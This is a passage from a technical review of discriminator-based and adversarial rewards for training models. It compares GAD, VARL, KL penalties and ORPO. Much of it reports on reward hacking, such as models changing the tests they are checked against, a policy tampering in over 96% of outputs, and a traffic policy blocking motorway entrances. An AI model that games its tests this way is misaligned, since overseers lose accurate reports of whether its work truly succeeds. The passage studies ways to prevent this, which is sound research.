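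The pool also adds an error. Suppose the student catches up and gives A 80% of the time. Fresh negatives would then give a gap of zero, but a pool that is still half A and half B gives a gap of 0.77, so the reward keeps pushing the student towards A. The error fades as newer answers replace older ones, but if the pool never changed, the student in this example would end up giving A every time. PARED has a permanent pool of this kind, because half the weight in every refit stays on the initial data. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the reward more accurate overall, but their proof assumes that the pool removes more random error than the squared bias it adds.

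They also argue that the pool keeps the discriminator from forgetting old faults. A student might first make up facts and later switch to unhelpful refusals. Fresh negatives would then contain only refusals, so the discriminator would stop training on invented facts, even though the student could easily go back to them. The pool keeps older examples in use, but it holds only 4,096 comparisons, enough for 16 training steps out of several hundred. The benefit in their experiments therefore probably comes more from smoothing the reward than from keeping old examples.

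That benefit was small but consistent. The pool beat plain GAD in all 24 comparisons, which covered two students, three AI judges and four test sets. Averaged over the test sets, the pool gained 1.0 to 2.0 points over plain GAD, which had itself gained 0.6 to 4.1 points over the untrained students. The paper notes that the 24 comparisons are not independent, because the judges scored the same answers.

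The discriminator was also steadier with the pool. In one run of each method, the researchers checked before each of 748 updates how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh one from the student. This accuracy fell below 50% six times with plain GAD and once with the pool. These dips were brief versions of the reversal in PARED's frozen run, and retraining soon corrected them.

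In theory, retraining the discriminator also weakens the reward as the student improves, because an ideal discriminator would give every answer the same score once the student matches the teacher. Wiliński and colleagues list this fading signal as a limitation of their method. The GAD runs had not reached that point, since the discriminator's average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool.

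Another compromise is to retrain the discriminator only when necessary. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model that plays chords along with live music, using −log(1−D) as the adversarial reward. Constant retraining made learning unstable, so the program updates the discriminator only when the policy's average adversarial reward is above 1.0. With an ideal, up-to-date discriminator, that average cannot exceed 0.69. A value above 1.0 therefore suggests that the policy has found outputs the discriminator overrates, which is when retraining is most useful.

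### Differences within a group

A discriminator can be 90% accurate at telling teacher from student and still give the student a poor training signal. GAD uses a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This step doesn't use the teacher's score. The division also removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Two answers that score 0 and 0.01 lead to the same update as two that score 0 and 1, and in the first case a tiny error in the scores could reverse the update.

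Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, argue that GAD's loss does nothing to prevent such small differences. They prove that for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, two student answers that both score 0 give a loss of 0.13, while scores of 1 and −1 give 0.18. An ideal discriminator still separates answers with different density ratios, so training does not have to flatten the scores. But if the discriminator has not learned which of the student's answers is more like the teacher's, it can lower the loss by giving them equal scores.

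In a full GAD run, the scores in about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread. This share was almost the same early and late in training, even though the student improved. In a smaller model, doubling the number of answers per prompt barely reduced the share.

The method adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's sorted scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1. It also standardises the scores before the policy update and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A standardised score of 2 becomes 2.83, while 0.5 becomes 0.35, so answers with extreme scores stand out more.

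With both changes, under 2% of groups had a low spread, and in all of those the eight answers were identical. One student's score on the main test rose from 48.44 with GAD to 50.19. The two changes seem to depend on each other early in training. After one pass of adversarial training, using only the first change gave a score of 47.52, worse than GAD, and using only the second gave 48.88. After two passes, using only the first gave 49.60.

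The drawback of the first change is that it requires a spread of scores even when several different answers are equally good. The discriminator must then rank them by something other than quality, and the student will learn from that ranking. RARO's tie option instead gives equally good answers equal rewards. Cui and colleagues have good evidence that their method improves GAD's results at this stage of training, but a student that had nearly matched its teacher would be a harder test.

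### Freezing the score and limiting the drift

A frozen discriminator can also work well if something else limits how far the policy moves. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, apply this to flow-matching models, which generate an image by gradually transforming random noise. They train one discriminator, once, to separate real images from those of the original model. Its log ratio becomes a fixed reward, and training maximises

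average reward − (1/λ) · KL(policy‖original model)

A larger λ means a weaker penalty. At λ = 1, the penalty makes exactly the correction that retraining would otherwise make. Let p be the probability of an image under the data, g₀ its probability under the original model and g its probability under the current policy. The frozen reward is log(p/g₀), and the KL penalty subtracts the average of log(g/g₀). Together they give

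log(p/g₀) − log(g/g₀) = log(p/g)

which is the up-to-date log ratio. If the frozen score is ideal, the best policy therefore matches the data. For other values of λ, the best policy is proportional to g₀ · (p/g₀)^λ. In the example of answers A and B, where the original model gives A 20% of the time and the data 80%, the policy ends at 80% with λ = 1 and at 98.5% with λ = 2. With no penalty it would always give A, like the chat model that tells only one joke.

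PARED's frozen run also had a KL penalty, but its weight was 0.01, which corresponds to λ = 100. The comparison is rough because PARED's reward is log D and GRPO rescales it, but a penalty that weak could hardly have constrained the policy.

The image results are strong. For one model, a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 9.38 to 2.62. But in one detailed comparison, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that results improved up to a λ of about 5 to 10 and then worsened. At 20 the images covered less of the variety in the data, and by 40 the model had collapsed onto a narrow range of images that the discriminator scored highly. The best setting was well above the theoretical value of 1. They attribute this to easier optimisation in practice. At λ = 10 the model collapsed without a gradient penalty on the discriminator.

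The discriminator's input mattered here, as it did in PARED. The discriminator was a simple linear function of features from a large pretrained image network, which left it few irrelevant details to reward. A discriminator trained from scratch on the images reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples, yet it gave the worst results of the four designs compared.

A KL penalty cannot fix that kind of reward. It keeps the policy near outputs that the discriminator has trained on, but does not correct any errors in the scores of those outputs. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

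## Using realism to restrain another reward

A policy can over-optimise a task reward as easily as a realism score. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to change the tests. Its output then usually stops resembling the demonstrations, and a discriminator can detect the difference. The penalty for unfamiliar sequences is a drawback when a policy should improve on its data, but here it is useful because it reduces the total reward for the exploit.

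Damani and colleagues built a method called VARL on this idea. A verifier assigns each output V = 1 if it passes and V = 0 if it fails, and the policy's reward is V · D, where D is the discriminator's score.

### Multiplying a pass by a realism score

The average reward is also a product:

average reward = pass rate × average D among passing outputs

Damani and colleagues chose the discriminator's score D itself because it is bounded and never negative. If they had used the log ratio instead, a passing output with D = 0.01 would earn −4.6 and a failing one would earn 0, so the policy would earn more by failing.

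The discriminator's training data includes only those policy outputs that pass the verifier. Failures get no reward whatever their score, and a discriminator trained on them could lower its loss by learning to recognise wrong answers, which the verifier already does. Leaving out failures also makes the score stricter. Suppose 20% of a policy's bug fixes pass, half of the passing fixes rewrite the whole program, none of the failing ones do, and 5% of human fixes are rewrites. Rewrites then make up 50% of the policy's passing fixes, and an ideal discriminator would give them a score of 0.09. If failures were included, rewrites would make up only 10% of the policy's fixes, and their score would rise to 0.33.

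### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model repaired faulty Python programs from programming competitions. The demonstrations were 22,000 human fixes, and the verifier ran each program's tests. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the model's reasoning. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Supervised training kept the edits small, as did training on the discriminator alone, but neither improved accuracy much.

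The second experiment used 25,000 stories that people wrote in response to Reddit prompts. The verifier was a language model that compared the policy's story with a human one, and a stronger model did the final judging. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Training with the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten.

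For the stories, the discriminator received short summaries. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, the policy's stories swung between long and short, and the verifier's reward was lower. The summaries removed this shortcut, but they may also have helped by giving the discriminator an opinion about quality, since the summarising model commented on each story's coherence, characters and originality.

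The third experiment used the number puzzle from RAL's tests, which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Countdown-Code*. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The verifier used in training runs the returned test, so a wrong answer can pass if the model has changed the test. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original test. VARL raised it from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on the original test did, with tampering in about 1% of outputs. Policies trained on the flawed verifier without a discriminator tampered in over 96% of outputs, with or without a KL penalty.

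The 1% may leave out one kind of tampering. The solution file also contains the puzzle's numbers and target, and Damani and colleagues describe their evaluation as running that file against the original test. If a policy changed the target to suit an easy answer, that answer would count as correct. Khalifa and colleagues, who check answers against the original puzzle, found that the same three-billion-parameter model, when trained without demonstrations, cheated only by changing the puzzle. VARL's policy had learned from demonstrations first, so it was more likely to change the test, as a larger model did after similar training in Khalifa and colleagues' study.

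Without a verifier, the discriminator's reward produced little or no gain in any of the three experiments. But on the puzzle, Bou and colleagues trained with a judge alone and matched the results of training with a verifier's reward. Their larger judge had 32 billion parameters and trained for 4,000 steps, whereas VARL's discriminator had three billion and its run lasted about 117 steps. Their smaller judge had 1.7 billion parameters and still did much better than VARL's discriminator alone, so longer training probably mattered as well as size.

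### Adding instead of multiplying

Long before VARL, Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, trained a molecule generator on a weighted sum of a discriminator's score and a chemical property. When solubility was the only reward, the generator produced single atoms and repetitive chains, which are soluble but useless. With the discriminator's score added, it produced more complex molecules.

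Damani and colleagues compared their product reward with the plain sum V + D. The choice made little difference to bug fixing, but the product did much better on the puzzle. The table shows a possible reason, assuming that the discriminator scores every honest output 0.5 and detects all tampering.

| Output | V | D | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
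| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tampered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Early in training, about 20% of honest attempts succeed. If the two rewards are added, an honest attempt at this stage earns 0.7 on average and tampering earns 1, so the policy learns to tamper. Honest attempts earn a higher reward than tampering only when more than half of them succeed. If the two rewards are multiplied, an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average and tampering earns 0. Bug fixing has no comparable shortcut that always passes.

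Weighting realism more heavily could also have corrected the sum. With V + 2D, an honest attempt would earn 1.2 on average, while tampering would still earn 1. Damani and colleagues compared the product only with an equally weighted sum, so the main advantage they demonstrate is that the product needs no tuning.

### How much tampering would an ideal discriminator allow?

A tenth of the demonstrations for the puzzle also tampered with the test, so an ideal discriminator would not reject tampering outright. If u is the share of tampering among the policy's passing outputs, the ideal scores are

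tampered: 0.1 / (0.1 + u)

honest: 0.9 / (0.9 + 1 − u)

When u is 1%, tampering scores 0.91 and honest work 0.48, so the discriminator encourages tampering. At 10% both score 0.5, and at 50% tampering scores 0.17 and honest work 0.64. Such a relative score restrains an exploit only after the policy has begun to overuse it. This fits the training run, where tampering rose near step 30 and then quickly fell almost to zero.

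If tampered and honest attempts passed equally often, tampering would settle at 10% of passing outputs, the same as in the demonstrations. But tampering always passes and honest attempts often fail, so the policy would keep tampering even at a somewhat lower score. If a share s of honest attempts succeed, the two kinds of attempt earn the same average reward when

0.1 / (0.1 + u) = s · 0.9 / (1.9 − u)

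At a success rate of 60%, this gives u = 21% of passing outputs, or about 14% of all outputs. The observed rate of about 1% was therefore much lower than an ideal, up-to-date discriminator would have allowed.

Part of the reason may be that half of the discriminator's negatives came from a random sample of all earlier passing outputs. The burst of tampering near step 30 stayed in that sample and kept the score for tampering low. By the same formula, this would explain the whole difference only if about 40% of the stored outputs were tampered. The program also skipped discriminator updates whenever accuracy on the latest outputs was above 80%, which could have preserved an old low score for a while.

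Alternatively, the discriminator may have distinguished the policy's tampering from the demonstrators'. The formula treats all tampered outputs alike, but Khalifa and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning after supervised training concentrates a model on one stereotyped way of cheating. A discriminator could give that version a low score and still score the more varied tampering in the demonstrations highly. The run was also short, so tampering may not have had time to return. A longer run using only fresh negatives would help separate these explanations.

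### KL penalties and whole outputs

Damani and colleagues also tried to restrain the policy with a KL penalty towards the supervised model, using coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. None prevented tampering. On the stories, the strongest penalty still left the policy further from human writing than VARL did, and it also limited the gain in win rate. They attribute these failures to the penalty's focus on single tokens, since a tampered output can share most of its tokens with an ordinary one.

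The token-level terms still add up to the divergence for the whole output, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains. A policy that tampers much more often than its starting model must therefore have a larger total divergence, even if most of its tokens are ordinary. The penalties in this experiment were very weak. If the starting model tampers once in a million outputs and the policy always tampers, the divergence is about log 1,000,000, or 13.8. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

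A KL penalty has another weakness, which the formula for the best policy makes clear. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it, the best policy under a reward R and a penalty with coefficient β is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β )

where π₀ is the starting model. An honest pass and a tampered pass both have R = 1, so both probabilities grow by the same factor. The penalty can hold both back, but it cannot favour the honest one. On a puzzle that the starting model almost never solves, nearly all of the passes will be tampered. VARL's discriminator can give the two kinds of pass different rewards.

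Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a stronger penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, on programming problems whose grader the model could exploit. Unlike Damani and colleagues' policy, their model had not first learned from tampered demonstrations. These are the results under the system prompt used in training:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tampering (%) |
|---|---|---|
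| Before reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary penalty stopped the tampering but also removed most of the gain in accuracy. The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' own method, which trains the policy under one prompt and applies the penalty to its responses under another. This method preserved most of the gain, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. A penalty computed from tokens can therefore prevent tampering, but the results depend heavily on its strength and the prompts it covers.

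How a program calculates the penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that programs commonly estimate the divergence between whole sequences from token-level terms. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the gradient for the whole sequence penalises each token for the divergence of all later tokens, while the token-level version penalises it only for its own. So the token-level version does not penalise the token that begins a change to the test for the unusual text it leads to. Damani and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for programs that use this version.

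KL penalties may become less dependable as policies become more capable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024) show theoretically that a KL penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent when the starting model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They consider current systems too weak to show this exact failure, but when they fine-tuned a language model, they found evidence that the result could plausibly matter in practice.

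### Restricting the states a policy visits

In tasks with many steps, small changes to a policy's actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than a sensible policy would takes similar actions, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

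Their method, ORPO, therefore compares how often the new policy and a trusted base policy visit each state, or each state-action pair. As in GAIL, a discriminator estimates the difference, but the reference data are the base policy's own behaviour. ORPO subtracts a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, written χ², which is the average over the new policy's steps of

(new policy's frequency / base policy's frequency) − 1

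The ratio of frequencies is (1−D)/D, where D is the realism score. It is 1 at D = 0.5, 19 at D = 0.05 and 99 at D = 0.01. The log ratio used in a KL penalty is 0, 2.9 and 4.6 at those scores, so chi-squared penalises much more heavily the steps that the base policy almost never takes.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one over the base policy's steps. If each reward is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

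true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in flawed reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

For example, if the flawed reward has a correlation of 0.6 with the true reward and rises by 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.67 when χ² = 4. When χ² = 9, the bound is negative, so the true reward could have fallen. The guarantee applies only if the policy sticks to steps that the base policy sometimes takes.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on several tasks with flawed rewards. In the traffic task, the reward was average speed, and an unrestrained policy learned to block motorway entrances so that cars already on the road could move faster. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

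| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

All the penalties prevented the collapse, but the penalty on state-action pairs allowed more improvement. Policies trained with it achieved 84% of the possible gain over the base policy on traffic and 86% on insulin, but only 11% on the pandemic task. These are best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

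The advantage of comparing state visits does not apply to VARL's experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that comparing state visits is equivalent to comparing actions for a chatbot that gives a single answer. They expect the two to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO policies still visited some states that the base policy never reached. They attribute this to giving the discriminator only a few updates per round, and training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. VARL instead skips updates when its discriminator becomes too accurate. The difference makes sense because ORPO subtracts its penalty, so the task reward can still guide the policy, whereas a VARL discriminator that rejected every passing output would reduce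 every reward to zero.

### Lost improvements and copied faults

A realism score penalises good outputs that differ from the data as well as exploits. Under VARL's product, a correct program written in a way that no demonstrator used has an ideal score of zero, so it earns no more than a program that fails. The pandemic result suggests how large the loss can be when the best behaviour is very different from the trusted policy's.

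Guimaraes and colleagues saw a similar limit with molecules. After supervised training, average solubility was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.78 when solubility was the only reward, but to only 0.55 when the discriminator was added. Some of that difference came from the trivial molecules that the discriminator was meant to discourage. But the discriminator also kept molecules near the average length in the training data, about 15 characters, while the averages without it ranged from 9 to 21 depending on the property. For drug-likeness, the best molecules only matched the best in the data.

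The loss of accuracy can also be small. Bou and colleagues tested a verifier's reward alone and multiplied by a judge's score. Adding the judge lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on the puzzle and 1.3 points on multiplication, and raised it by 9.7 points on chemical formulas. Short answers leave little room for unusual methods, so these tasks may understate the loss. Bou and colleagues also observed little tampering on the puzzle, which they contrast with Damani and colleagues' use of tampered demonstrations. VARL's large advantage there therefore depends partly on a policy that had already learned to tamper.

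Conversely, a discriminator accepts faults that are common in its reference data. In Khalifa and colleagues' original dataset, about 1.2% of the demonstrations contained tampering, because the model that wrote them sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. After supervised training on this data and then reinforcement learning, one seven-billion-parameter model tampered in 96% of its outputs. When they removed those demonstrations before training, tampering stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any remedy they tried.

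Removing bad demonstrations requires a reliable check, but the check only has to run once, on a fixed dataset. A discriminator can also discourage exploits that nobody has thought to check for, if they are rare in the demonstrations and visible in its input. In the puzzle experiment, the discriminator received both files. With only the solution, it would have had no direct way to detect a changed test.
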